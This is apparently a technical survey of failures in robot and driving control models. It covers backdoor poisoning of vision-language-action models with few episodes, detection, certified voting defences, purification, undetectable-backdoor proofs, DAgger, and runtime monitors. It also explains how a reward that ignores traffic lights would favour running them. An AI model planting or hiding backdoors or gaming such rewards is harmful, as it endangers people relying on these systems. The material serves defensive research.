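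Bühler and Schutera call it an open question for robots whether the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned episodes or their share of the dataset. The experiments with control models can't settle it, because researchers kept the dataset roughly the same size as they varied the amount of poison, so the number and the share rose together. A proper test would be to add the same few poisoned episodes to larger and larger sets of clean ones.

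The figure of 250 documents can't be applied directly to robots. An average episode in the LeRobot collection has about 460 frames, so three episodes supply almost 1,400 training examples, although most look nearly the same.

The timing of the poisoning also matters. SmolVLA had already been trained on a large, clean community dataset, but three bad episodes in the much smaller fine-tuning set still planted the behaviour. A developer who downloads a well-made model and adapts it with a few hundred demonstrations should therefore worry most about those demonstrations.

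### Manipulated behavioural data outside the laboratory

People have also faked behavioural data outside research on control models. In February 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published a video of himself pulling a handcart of 99 smartphones through the city. Google Maps showed a traffic jam on almost empty streets, because the slowly moving phones looked like cars stuck in traffic.

Weckert misled a live service, so what he did was closer to crafting an input at the time of use than to poisoning. It would have become poisoning if someone had later trained a model on that day's traffic records. He needed no access to Google's computers, only a way to produce records that looked like those of ordinary drivers. An outsider who wanted to influence driving data collected from a fleet would be in a similar position.

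People who mean no harm may also plant behaviours. Guo and colleagues propose their starting-pose trigger as a watermark, which would let the owner of a dataset check whether somebody else's robot learned from it. In their tests, the correct pose ranked first among the candidates 97.3% of the time. A developer who used such a dataset without knowing about the watermark could sell a robot that misbehaves whenever it starts from that pose.

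## Can poisoned data or a planted behaviour be found and removed?

Developers can look for poisoned data before training, limit its effect during training, or search the finished model for a planted behaviour. Which of these works depends largely on the attacker. Checking incoming data may catch someone who uploads a few bad demonstrations, but it doesn't help a customer who receives only the finished model.

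### Checking the data before training

The easiest precaution is to record who supplied each demonstration and whether anyone has changed it since. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) notes a general agreement that tracing data to its source is critical for security. A developer who finds a bad episode in LeRobot's community collection could use such a record to see which of the 481 datasets it came from and recheck everything else from the same contributor. If the recording program also stores a digital fingerprint of each file, the developer can tell whether a labelling firm later altered the recorded actions. Neither measure exposes a staged scene, because the file is a genuine recording of it.

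A developer can also search for examples that produce unusual activity inside a network. The first step is to train a model on the suspect data and record its internal activity $h_i$ for each example. If $\bar h$ is the average activity and $v$ is the direction in which the activity varies most, each example gets the score

$$s_i = \bigl((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\bigr)^2$$

A model that has learned a planted behaviour must represent the trigger somehow, so the poisoned examples may stand out in its internal representations even if they look ordinary to a person. The developer scores the training examples by how much they stand out, then inspects or removes those with the highest scores. A 2018 method called Spectral Signatures works roughly this way. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 method, BYE, that instead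 groups examples by the network's attention, which reflects how strongly it uses each part of the input.

Robot data may suit these methods less well than the images and captions they were built for. In data pooled from many laboratories, the largest differences are probably between rooms, and a few poisoned episodes may hardly affect them. Rare but valuable recordings, such as emergency stops, may also get the highest scores.

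### Tracing a bad action to its source

After a robot misbehaves, a developer can try to identify the demonstrations responsible. Data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour would change without a given demonstration. Retraining the model without it would measure this directly, but checking each of 300 demonstrations would take 300 training runs. *TUCO* (2026), a method for choosing simulated demonstrations to train real robots, therefore uses a faster approximation called an influence function.

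Let $f$ measure the behaviour in question, such as the log-probability of the bad action. For a model with parameters $\theta$ and $n$ demonstrations, removing demonstration $z$ changes $f$ by approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z;\theta)$$

The last factor describes how $z$ affects the parameters through its training error $\ell$. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training error on the whole dataset rises when the parameters change in each direction, and the first factor describes how the behaviour changes with the parameters.

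Suppose a model has a single parameter, its steering angle on one bend, and learns from five demonstrations of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60 degrees. Minimising squared error gives the average, 20 degrees. The formula predicts that removing the 60-degree demonstration would lower the angle by 8 degrees, while retraining without it would lower the angle by 10. The estimate is rough, but it picks out the right demonstration without retraining.

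Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) extended this from single actions to whole tasks in *CUPID*. They had the robot attempt the task and estimated how much each demonstration contributed to each action it took. For each demonstration, they then added up its contributions in successful runs and subtracted those in failed ones. A demonstration with a low total is a candidate for removal.

In one test, a real robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf, and it should have pulled horizontally only if no other book lay on top. Every demonstration showed correct behaviour, as in the poisoned racing game, but most demonstrations of horizontal pulling had a white background. When the background was white, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and it succeeded in 11 of 25 runs. The method traced the failures to the demonstrations of horizontal pulling with a white background.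 After the team removed the demonstrations that the method ranked as most harmful, the robot succeeded in 21 of 25 runs.

Agia and colleagues did not test deliberate poisoning. Their method needs examples of the failure, and a backdoor may produce none until someone presents the trigger. The method therefore looks more useful for investigating an incident than for screening a dataset. It also ignores interactions between demonstrations. If three poisoned episodes teach the same behaviour, removing any one of them may change little, so the method could estimate a small effect for each. The calculation takes about as much computation as training the model, and the real-robot datasets had only 120 to 160 demonstrations.

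### Limiting what a few demonstrations can change

Some training methods limit the effect of poisoned demonstrations without identifying them. One splits the demonstrations into 50 separate parts, trains a model on each part and has the models vote on every action. A fixed calculation on each demonstration's contents determines its part, so adding a demonstration doesn't move any others to a different part.

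Suppose 40 models vote to brake and 10 vote to drive on. An added demonstration reaches only one model. At worst, it turns a vote for braking into a vote for driving on, which narrows the lead by two. After 14 such changes the vote is 26 to 24, and the car still brakes. A fifteenth would produce a tie. If the winning action has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up has $V_2$, then $k$ poisoned demonstrations cannot change the decision as long as

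$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k+1$$

Researchers call such a guarantee a certificate. The limit of 14 applies to added demonstrations. Replacing a genuine demonstration with a poisoned one can affect two models, the one that loses the original and the one that receives the replacement, so the limit for replacements is seven. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), the first study to certify control models against poisoning in this way, counts a replacement as two changes.

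The limit is a number of demonstrations, not a share of the dataset, so adding data raises it only if the developer also adds models or the votes become more one-sided. Each model also needs enough data to learn the task. The 320 clean episodes that Bühler and Schutera used to fine-tune SmolVLA would give each of 50 models about six. Voting works best when the models choose from a short list of actions, because 50 models will rarely choose exactly the same steering angle.

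This defence suits a developer who accepts data from many uploaders and expects only a few to be dishonest. It does not protect against an employee who can edit the whole dataset, and Wu and colleagues warn that it fails if the attacker can modify the training algorithm. The certificate also applies to only one observation at a time. A 40-to-10 vote on an ordinary image does not apply to the same scene with a trigger in it, where the models would have to vote again.

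### From one action to a whole run

A guarantee for one action doesn't cover a whole trajectory. If poisoning changes an early action, the car ends up somewhere else, and the votes counted along its original route no longer apply. The whole route is certain to stay the same only if every action along it does, and if the surroundings always respond to an action in the same way. The number of changes that a run can tolerate is therefore set by its weakest step:

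$$K_{\text{run}} = \min_t K_t$$

A run might have 999 steps with votes of 40 to 10 and one step with a vote of 26 to 24. A single changed model could tie the vote at that step, so the whole run has no guarantee. Wu and colleagues call such moments bottleneck states and give the example of the game Pong, where one bad action as the ball reaches the paddle can lose the round.

A lower limit on the total reward can be calculated by following every action that a given amount of poisoning could cause, but the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of steps. Liu, Cullen and colleagues' *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this search can cover at most 400 steps in the Atari game Freeway, where a run normally has 2,000, and 75 of 600 in Breakout.

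The 2025 study avoids the search by adding noise during training, a technique from differential privacy that limits how much any one record can affect the result. If $J$ is the clean model's average reward and $b$ is the largest possible reward, the poisoned model's average reward $\tilde J$ satisfies

$$\tilde J \ge e^{-\varepsilon}(J - b\delta)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ measure how much the allowed poisoning can change the outcome of training. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a negligible $\delta$, the poisoned model keeps at least 61% of the reward. On Freeway, the method guaranteed that the model would keep at least half the reward with up to 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned.

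The study gives 0.008% as the corresponding figure for the voting method, but this comparison is doubtful. The Freeway dataset had 976 trajectories, and 0.008% of that is less than a tenth of one trajectory, so the figure presumably refers to a much larger dataset. A fairer comparison looks at single actions, using versions of the two methods that scored about equally in ordinary play. On Freeway, the average action tolerated about 59 changed trajectories with added noise and 10 with voting. On Breakout, the figures were 7.6 and 6.6.

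The noise lowered the ordinary score on Freeway from 20.1 to 16.6. A guarantee about average reward is also weak for a car, since a car that drove perfectly on half its trips and crashed on the rest might satisfy it.

Language models face the same difficulty, because each token (piece of text) they produce affects the next. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split a dataset among 20 models. With one example changed, simple voting guaranteed only about the first six tokens of an answer on average. OpenVLA uses seven tokens for a single arm movement, so a six-token guarantee wouldn't cover a complete movement.

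Ghitu and Wicker got a much stronger result for choosing which software tool to call, using 500 models. For the median answer, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 of the 50,000 training examples to turn it into a different valid call. Running all the models in turn on one processor took 150 seconds, which is far too slow for a robot, although running them in parallel would remove most of the delay. Voting also gave more protection than it could guarantee. In another test, with 10% of the data poisoned, it cut one attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

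### Detecting a backdoor as the robot runs

A customer who buys a finished model may have no access to its training data. *TMT* (October 2026) describes a detector for this situation. The customer needs access to the model's internal activity and some trusted runs without the trigger, but doesn't need to know what the trigger is. One part of the detector learns what the inputs to the main network normally look like, and another learns to predict how the activity changes from one layer to the next. A large enough deviation in either sets off an alarm.

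The team trained the detector on runs of three LIBERO tasks and tested it on others, using poisoned versions of OpenVLA-OFT. They compared it with several methods, including one from *TrustVLA* (2026) that looks for a small image region that makes the network's uncertainty abnormal but lets it return to normal when masked.

| Planted behaviour | TMT: triggered runs caught | TMT: false alarms | TrustVLA: triggered runs caught | TrustVLA: false alarms |
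|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the task | 100% | 0.57% | 100% | 0.57% |
| Do a different task | 83.4% | 8.57% | 18.0% | 50.9% |
| Open the gripper | 73.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

TrustVLA's method was as good as TMT on the first attack, which used a visible patch, but poor on the others. Monitors built for ordinary failures also did badly on the second attack, probably because a robot that carries out the wrong task may make entirely normal movements.

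TMT's results depend on an earlier incident, because the second part of the detector can't start until the layers it monitors have been selected, which happens only after the first part has flagged a suspicious run on a familiar task. On unfamiliar tasks, the first part alone caught 0.57% of the runs redirected to a different task and 15.2% of those in which the gripper opened. The detector would therefore probably miss a trigger that first appeared during an unfamiliar task. For the gripper attack, the alarm came on average almost six observations after the trigger appeared, by which time the robot might already have dropped what it was holding.

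False alarms matter because triggers should be rare. If the trigger for a different task appeared in one run out of 10,000, the detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. It did better on a real robot arm, where it caught every triggered run on two unfamiliar tasks without a false alarm. However, the percentages suggest that this test included only about 60 ordinary runs, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5%. The test was also probably easy, since a much simpler method based on the robot's joint readings did equally well.

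### Removing a planted behaviour

An alarm can stop a robot, but it doesn't repair the model. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to keep the robot working by masking suspicious parts of the image and reconstructing it without the trigger. The planted behaviour stays in the model, and the method doesn't work against a trigger that isn't in the image, such as a starting pose.

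The *TMT* team also tried purification, which means removing the planted behaviour from the model. They ran the poisoned model in two matching scenes, one with the trigger and one without, and in both scenes carried out the actions it chose in the one without. They then trained a copy of the model to choose those actions whether or not the trigger was present. With the trigger present, success at the original task rose from 0.4% or less to between 92.2% and 95.5% for the three attacks, while success without it changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. These results are preliminary, and the method requires someone to know the trigger well enough to reproduce it, so it could repair a model after an incident but could not remove a backdoor that nobody has found.

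Further training on clean data can remove a planted behaviour without the defender knowing the trigger, but it is unreliable. In the 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, it almost completely removed three of six planted behaviours from two vision-language models, but the other three still worked in 92 to 99% of cases. *TrustVLA* reports that at least one planted behaviour in a vision-language-action model also survived such training.

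Newer methods edit the model's parameters directly. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, start from the publicly released version of a model and train it for a few steps on clean examples. They compare the resulting changes with those in the suspect version. In their tests, most of the main directions of change were within 30 degrees of each other, but one was typically more than 70 degrees away and carried the planted behaviour. If $\Delta W$ is the total change in the suspect parameters $W$, and $D$ holds the suspicious directions, the repaired parameters are

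$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W - \Delta W\, D D^{\top}$$

This reduced the attacks' success to nearly zero. Liu and colleagues got similar results by restoring the original values of the most fragile parts of the layers that connect vision to language.

Both studies tested captions and answers to questions about images, so they offer no direct evidence about actions. The methods might work on a VLA that a developer has fine-tuned from a clean public model. They are harder to apply to a newly added action module, because it has no earlier version to restore. The methods also can't find poison that was already in the public model. A slight loss of accuracy that hardly affects a caption could matter more in a robot, where small errors compound.

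### What theory rules out

No general test can find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any model that no efficient program can detect by trying inputs. The proof relies on digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. Without the attacker's secret key, finding an input that sets off the backdoor would be as hard as forging a signature.

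For some kinds of model, even reading all the parameters doesn't help find a backdoor. The attacker can use the agreed training program and data while controlling only the random numbers used in training, so a perfect check of the demonstrations would find nothing wrong. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends this work to a wider range of networks. These proofs rest on cryptographic assumptions and concern an attacker who controls the training. They don't show that someone who uploads three bad demonstrations can hide them equally well.

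Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that no detector works against every possible attacker, unless the data can take very few values. They stress that detection can still succeed in specific situations. Every detector therefore has to assume something about the attack, as TrustVLA's method does by looking for a small region of the image.

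El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue more broadly that a model trained on large amounts of mixed data from many users can't be both highly accurate and secure. Training repeatedly averages the adjustments suggested by different examples, and they argue that securing this process is unlikely to be easier than estimating an average when some contributors lie. Suppose honest drivers steer between 5 and 15 degrees on a bend, and 10 on average. If one contributor in ten always reports 15, the reports stay within the normal range but the average moves to 10.5. If honest drivers steered between 9 and 11, a liar who stayed within that range could move the average only to 10.1. Small shifts can occur in many parameters at once, so the total error can be greater in large models.

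The argument draws on proven limits for averaging, but it doesn't prove that any particular robot model is insecure. It is also weaker for a company that records its own demonstrations, since El-Mhamdi and colleagues distinguish user-generated data from the output of sensors that someone owns and audits.

Defenders may be able to neutralise even an undetectable backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) uses a property called random self-reducibility, which lets a program work out the answer for one input from the answers for other, random-looking inputs. Suppose a model should multiply any number by 3 but has a planted wrong answer for 5. To get the answer for 5, a program can run the model on 7 and 2 and subtract the results, $21 - 6 = 15$. If the program picks the second number at random each time, the model is unlikely to receive the trigger, and nobody needs to know the trigger.

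The study proves that such defences work for certain restricted classes of mathematical function, but describes its evidence for real-world models as preliminary. The defences depend on a known rule relating the correct outputs for different inputs, and no such rule is known for turning camera images into steering angles.

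## Which changes to data and training reduce failures?

Most failures of cloned models happen without an attacker. The recordings of human behaviour used for training may lack the situations that the model's own mistakes lead to, contain almost no emergencies, or link the right action to an irrelevant cue. Developers have remedies for each of these problems, but a remedy for one often doesn't fix the others.

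### Labelling the model's own mistakes

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the standard remedy for compounding errors. Ross and colleagues designed it to work in rounds:

1. An expert does the task, and the developer trains a first model on the recordings.
2. The model does the task itself while a recorder stores every situation it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. The expert says what they would have done in each of those situations.
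4. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new model on the whole collection.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the model that does best in validation.

If the first model drifts 60 centimetres to the right, the next training set contains images from that position, along with the steering needed to return. The expert can share control in the early rounds so a poor model doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never reach.

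After enough rounds, at least one of the models makes almost as few errors in the situations it encounters itself as the best single candidate would make on all the situations collected. The number of extra failed steps then grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. In the earlier example of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the worst case falls from ten failed steps to 0.2 plus a constant, provided the expert can correct any mistake with at most two extra failed steps.

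If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the run, the bound is no better than before. DAgger also can't supply missing inputs, such as the sound of a siren.

DAgger requires the expert to label many situations. At ten decisions a second, an hour of driving produces 36,000 of them, and a driver who labels them from a recording has to judge how far to turn the wheel without seeing how the car would respond. Collecting the situations on a real road is also dangerous, because a half-trained model has to make mistakes before the expert can show how to recover. Many developers therefore run DAgger in a simulator and use a program as the expert.

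Gao and colleagues found that leading driving models fail simple turns. They then adapted the lane-keeping model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The model's developers hadn't designed it for turns at junctions. Gao and colleagues trained only 5% of its parameters, first on human driving logs and then on situations the model reached in the AlpaSim simulator. A program with access to the map labelled each of those situations with a path back to the lane.

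The share of turns passed on AlpaSim rose from 19.0% to 50.9% after training on the logs, and to 75.9% after the closed-loop stage (DAgger), so more than half of the gain came from the logs. On the other two simulators, the complete training raised the pass rate from 11% to 56% (Odyssey) and from 3% to 47% (HUGSIM). Leaving the self-generated situations out of the final training lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points on each of the three simulators. HUGSIM is a better test of transfer than Odyssey because 68 of Odyssey's 100 scenes overlap with the training logs, although the team found no sign that the overlap helped the model.

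The finished model still failed a quarter to a half of the turns, and it ran 27 of the 64 red lights it met on Odyssey. The map program corrected only the car's path across the road, so the model could not learn to stop from the closed-loop labels.

### Which ingredients helped

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the same approach one component at a time. Their version came third in NVIDIA's 2026 AlpaSim driving challenge. The full system averaged 0.907 across 433 test scenes, each scored from 0 to 1.

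| Removed from the full system | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Speed limit based on the car ahead | −0.150 |
| Corrected examples from the model's own driving | −0.117 |
| Logged frames seen from a shifted position | −0.063 |
| Memory of the planned route | −0.042 |

The five closed-loop rounds together raised the score by 0.142, but the last three contributed only 0.027 of that.

Training labels had to fit the situation the model was in. Training an earlier version to imitate the human logs of the same scenes lowered its score by 0.071. A log shows where the human driver's car was at another moment, which can be the wrong target for a model that has drifted elsewhere. Training for longer on human logs gave the lowest path error among comparable versions, but also the most collisions and departures from the road.

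DAgger mainly fixed steering. On turns, the car strayed from its route in 3 scenes, down from 21, while at-fault front collisions stayed at about 15 across all 433 scenes. The training gave the model no signal to slow down, and a hand-written rule prevented many collisions with the car ahead. Without that rule, front collisions rose to 76. Gao and colleagues didn't test whether DAgger could teach braking.

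### Recovery from deliberate deviations

A developer can also create deviations on purpose, usually by pushing the car off its line, labelling the path back, and training the model on that data. This seems well suited to models that fail because they don't correct a heading error of a few degrees inside a junction.

In the turning study, Gao and colleagues tried this training on the model already trained with DAgger. The model then completed 23 of 27 turns during which they pushed the car, compared with 14 for a control model trained for equally long without the new data. On undisturbed turns, the retrained model did no better than the control in any simulator, and its pass rate in HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower.

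The model had learned a new shortcut, which was to find its way back by following the planned route. This worked in the recovery data because the route always ran along the correct lane, but Odyssey's routes can be metres away from the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the model had driven cleanly before, it now managed only 2 with the supplied route but 11 with an accurate one.

The team then shifted the route at random during training so that the model couldn't rely on it. This removed the extra dependence on the route, and the new models' pass rate on Odyssey turns was 8 to 9 points higher than their predecessors'. Most of that gain came from the extra training, as the team found by training a control model for just as long without the new data.

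Despite these results, other forms of recovery data may still help. The shifted frames in *Lao Siji* are a similar idea, and removing them lowered the score. They may have helped because they surrounded every logged frame and were part of the training from the start, though the team didn't test this explanation.

Another approach is to train the model to copy how the expert would react to a small change. Suppose an expert program steers by $u = -0.5x$ when the car is a distance $x$ from the lane centre, but every recording has $x = 0$. A model that never steers matches those recordings perfectly. Training that also compares slopes would detect the error, because the model's slope is 0 and the expert's is −0.5. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) builds on this idea, adds a controller that compensates for disturbances such as wind, and tests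 the combination on a simulated drone. The approach requires the slopes of the expert's policy, which a program can supply but a log of human driving doesn't contain.

### Learning from operators who take over

Robots at work often have a person nearby who can take control when something is about to go wrong. In HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger, this operator's corrections become new training examples. Taking over is safer than letting the model fail, and the operator labels only the moments that need correcting. The operator also sees the effect of each correction as they make it, so they don't have to imagine how they would steer while watching a recording.

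Retraining a large model after every batch of corrections is slow. The small correction module of Guo and colleagues avoids this, because it learns while the operator is still working and leaves the large model unchanged. They tested it on a real arm that had to push three kinds of plug into a power strip. The base model, π0.5, had learned from five hours of demonstrations, and each method then had two hours of human work:

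| Method | USB | Two-pin | Three-pin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 0% | 10% | 20% | 10.0% |
| HG-DAgger | 10% | 10% | 40% | 20.0% |
| HIL-SERL (reinforcement learning) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Correction module | 40% | 50% | 70% | 53.3% |

Each figure for a plug comes from only ten attempts. The true average for the correction module could plausibly be between 36% and 70%, which is still a clear improvement on the base model.

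Operators slow down near the socket because remote control is awkward, and a module that copies their actions directly also copies the slowdown. The team therefore kept the operator's path in the labels but used the base model's pace. Without this adjustment, success on the simulated pad task fell from 95.0% to 77.5%.

The method also depends on an attentive operator, because training treats the robot's action as acceptable whenever the operator doesn't intervene. If the operator looks away for a minute, any mistakes the robot makes in that minute count as acceptable, and a fault that nobody can see in time never leads to a correction. Training also pulls the module's adjustments towards zero in situations without takeovers. This limits the harm the module can do in those situations, but it also means the module mainly repairs failures that have already occurred at that site.

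### Generating dangerous scenes

None of these methods provides many examples of emergencies. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that safety-critical situations make up less than 0.03% of driving time. At that rate, 1,000 hours of recorded driving would contain less than 18 minutes of them.

The team first checked why two planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, crashed in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that puts other vehicles on a collision course with the car. In about 96% of the crashes, the planner had detected the other vehicle but didn't respond well, so the team kept the vision system fixed and retrained only the planning part.

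The researchers searched for movements of one nearby vehicle that would bring a particular planner close to a crash. Rendering realistic video for every attempt would have taken far too long, so they ran the search on a copy of the planning part that received the positions of objects instead of images. They calculated a safe escape for each dangerous scene and discarded scenes that had none. For each planner, they rendered 50 scenes of 5.4 seconds, four and a half minutes in total, and trained it on the escapes mixed with ordinary driving.

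| 50 added training scenes | SparseDrive: collisions | DiffusionDrive: collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from deviations, no dangerous vehicle | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted dangers | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Dangers generated against the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Dangers generated against this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Collision rates in ordinary driving barely changed. In the table, each planner improved most on scenes generated to target it, which suggests that planners have individual weaknesses. A developer who changes the planner may therefore need to generate new scenes.

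The test behind these figures is narrow. Each training scene has one dangerous vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists. In a side experiment with scripted dangers, labels that always specified hard braking reduced DiffusionDrive's collisions to 33.1%, almost as low as the 30.8% reached with calculated escapes. Stopping is usually enough because the test has no cross traffic, so a low collision rate doesn't prove that a planner has learned when to swerve and when to brake.

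A second study, *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026), found that the benefit depends on the planner. The researchers turned ordinary recordings into 100 dangerous training scenes. Training on these scenes cut SparseDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP from 52.7% to 28.2%, but UniAD's only from 66.7% to 65.2%. UniAD did improve on new scenes of the same kind as the training scenes, where the error of its planned path three seconds ahead fell from 16.8 metres to 2.0.

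SparseDrive chooses among a fixed set of path shapes, to which Theocharous and colleagues had added evasive ones. They suggest that this made the new behaviour easier to learn, but they didn't test the idea on UniAD. Before SparseDrive trained on the scenes, the new shapes alone raised its collision rate to 57.0%. SparseDrive's result may also be slightly too favourable, because closed-loop performance peaked early in training and the team reported the model from that point. SparseDrive's starting collision rates in the two studies, 28.0% and 52.7%, differ so much that only the changes within each study are comparable.

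### Reinforcement learning after cloning

Reinforcement learning needs no expert to label each situation. The model starts as a clone, tries actions, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a higher reward. Because it learns from the results of its own actions, this addresses compounding errors, and it can in principle make the model better than the people it copied. Developers often add a penalty for straying from the clone:

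$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Bigl( r(o_t,a_t) - \lambda\,\lVert a_t - a_t^{\text{clone}} \rVert^2 \Bigr)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger $\lambda$ preserves more of the clone's behaviour, including its faults, and gives the reward less influence. According to Guo and colleagues, the RL Token method uses a penalty of this kind, while Policy Decorator puts a fixed limit on the size of the correction.

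Trial and error takes many attempts, and on a real robot some of them break things. HIL-SERL's 3.3% on the plug task shows how little two hours of training can achieve when the only reward is for a completed insertion, but it is weak evidence of what longer training would do. Driving models can practise in simulators, though this takes a lot of computing. Some developers avoid this by scoring plans made from recorded frames. Gao and colleagues list AutoVLA among the models trained with such scores as rewards. A model trained this way never has to continue from where its own plan led, so it loses the main advantage of trial and error over cloning.

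Reinforcement learning also brings a new risk, because it trains the model to maximise the stated reward even where that reward is wrong. The AlpaSim challenge score shows how easily this could happen, since it doesn't take traffic lights into account. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the route. Otherwise the score is $\min(p/0.8,\,1)$, where $p$ is the car's progress as a fraction of the human driver's.

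A model that stops at a red light, sets off late and covers 60% of the human's distance gets 0.75 on this score. If it instead drives through with a one-in-ten chance of causing a collision, it gets 0.9 on average, so training on the score would favour running the light. When Gao and colleagues made their car stop exactly where the human had and wait for the same time, the score didn't measurably improve. The other cars replay a recording and don't react, so one may hit a car that stops correctly but sets off a little late.

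An engineer can add a penalty for running red lights, but must also account for school buses, hand signals and everything else that people respect without being told. A developer could instead infer the reward from human behaviour, but this brings back the difficulty of telling preferences from mistakes. Cloning at least copies some of these unwritten rules without anyone having to specify them.

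### Designing the dataset

The recovery data showed that extra practice doesn't remove a misleading cue if the cue is just as reliable during that practice. To make such cues unreliable in robot-arm data, Xing and colleagues recommend varying the task and the surroundings independently within each collection. They also recommend that different collections share some objects, viewpoints or instructions.

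The team provided such an overlap by filming a third object from both viewpoints, which raised π0's success in the swapped tests from 20% to 75%. When they instead had an image model redraw each scene from the other camera's position, which required no new recordings, success rose to 55%.

In another test, swapping objects between images made the robot rely less on the misleading cue. On a scale where 1 means the robot always follows the cue, its score fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on a real arm and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. The swapped images were too crude to test success rates fairly. Nobody has shown that these edits work across a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment.

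Varying everything is impractical, so Xing and colleagues advise developers to hold some things fixed. A warehouse robot whose camera is bolted in place may not need demonstrations from other angles, but it is likely to fail if someone later moves the camera.

Removing data or giving it less weight can also help. The RT-X models used only 11 carefully filtered collections from Open X-Embodiment, and other researchers improved performance by giving less weight to the most fragmented parts of Open X-Embodiment. In the *Lao Siji* experiments, removing one block of additional human driving raised the score by 0.033. Data attribution can identify individual demonstrations to remove, but only after the robot has failed.

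Better-designed data makes a model less likely to rely on shortcuts, but it still doesn't include the situations that the model's own errors lead to. Making the data more varied can also make it less secure, because pooling recordings from more laboratories or volunteers means trusting more people.

### What scale alone fixes

More data of the same kind reduces errors caused by too few examples. It also adds rare events, but slowly. If critical situations take up 0.03% of driving time, collecting 100 hours of them requires more than 330,000 hours of recordings. Waymo's forecasting study used 447,000 hours, and based on its fitted curve, some failures would remain no matter how much computation was used.

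Adding more data does little to fix a weakness that the new data shares. Models trained on Open X-Embodiment's million episodes still learned shortcuts, and Xing and colleagues warn that adding more collections with the same fragmented structure can make generalisation worse. More data also can't supply an input that the recorder never captured, and it doesn't reliably dilute poisoned examples.

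## What can catch or contain a failure while the model runs?

Even a control model trained on good data sometimes fails, so developers often add software to catch or contain failures. A runtime monitor watches the model and raises an alarm when a run seems to be going wrong, which helps only if a person or another system can respond in time. A safety filter changes or blocks any action that would break a stated limit. It needs no outside response, but it guards only against dangers that its designers described.

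### What a monitor looks for

A monitor can detect unfamiliar input by comparing the network's internal representation of the current image with those from earlier successful runs, and raise an alarm if they are far apart. These alarms can be false, because a model can often cope with unfamiliar input. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, tested three such detectors on a simulated task in which two robot arms close a box. With familiar boxes, the detectors raised false alarms in only 2 to 5% of successful runs. With boxes of new sizes, the robot succeeded 41% of the time, and all three detectors raised false alarms in every successful run.

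Disagreement between successive plans is more closely tied to behaviour. Suppose a robot plans two seconds ahead and makes a new plan every half second, so two successive plans share a second and a half. If the first plan goes left around a cup and the next goes right, the robot may hit the cup. Agia's method, STAC, samples many plans each time, because a model that is free to choose either side will produce both kinds even when nothing is wrong. It then adds up the differences over the run:

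$$\eta = \sum_i D\bigl(p_i^{\text{old}},\, p_i^{\text{new}}\bigr)$$

Here $p_i^{\text{old}}$ and $p_i^{\text{new}}$ are the distributions of planned actions for the shared period, before and after the $i$-th new plan, and $D$ measures how much they differ. If half the samples go left and half go right both times, $D$ is close to zero.

A robot can move an object smoothly to the wrong place while its successive planned actions remain consistent, so STAC can miss the failure. In tests where most failures were of this kind, STAC caught only 44% of all failures. Agia therefore added a progress check that uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is on course, based on a video of the run so far, the task description and the time limit. The combined monitor, Sentinel, caught 93% of the failures in those tests, with a false-alarm rate 7 percentage points higher than STAC's.

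The next table also includes FLOAT, from *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025). FLOAT compares the model's internal features over the whole run so far with those from each demonstration and uses the closest match as its score.

| Monitor | Task | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Closing boxes of new sizes (simulated) | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s |
| Progress check | Same | 69% | 5% | 21.0 s |
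| Sentinel | Same | 100% | 10% | 14.3 s |
| STAC | Pushing a chair (real robot) | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| Progress check | Same | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| Sentinel | Same | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |
| FLOAT | Pouring marbles (real robot) | 98% | 9% | not given |
| FLOAT | Hanging a mug (real robot) | 78% | 18% | not given |

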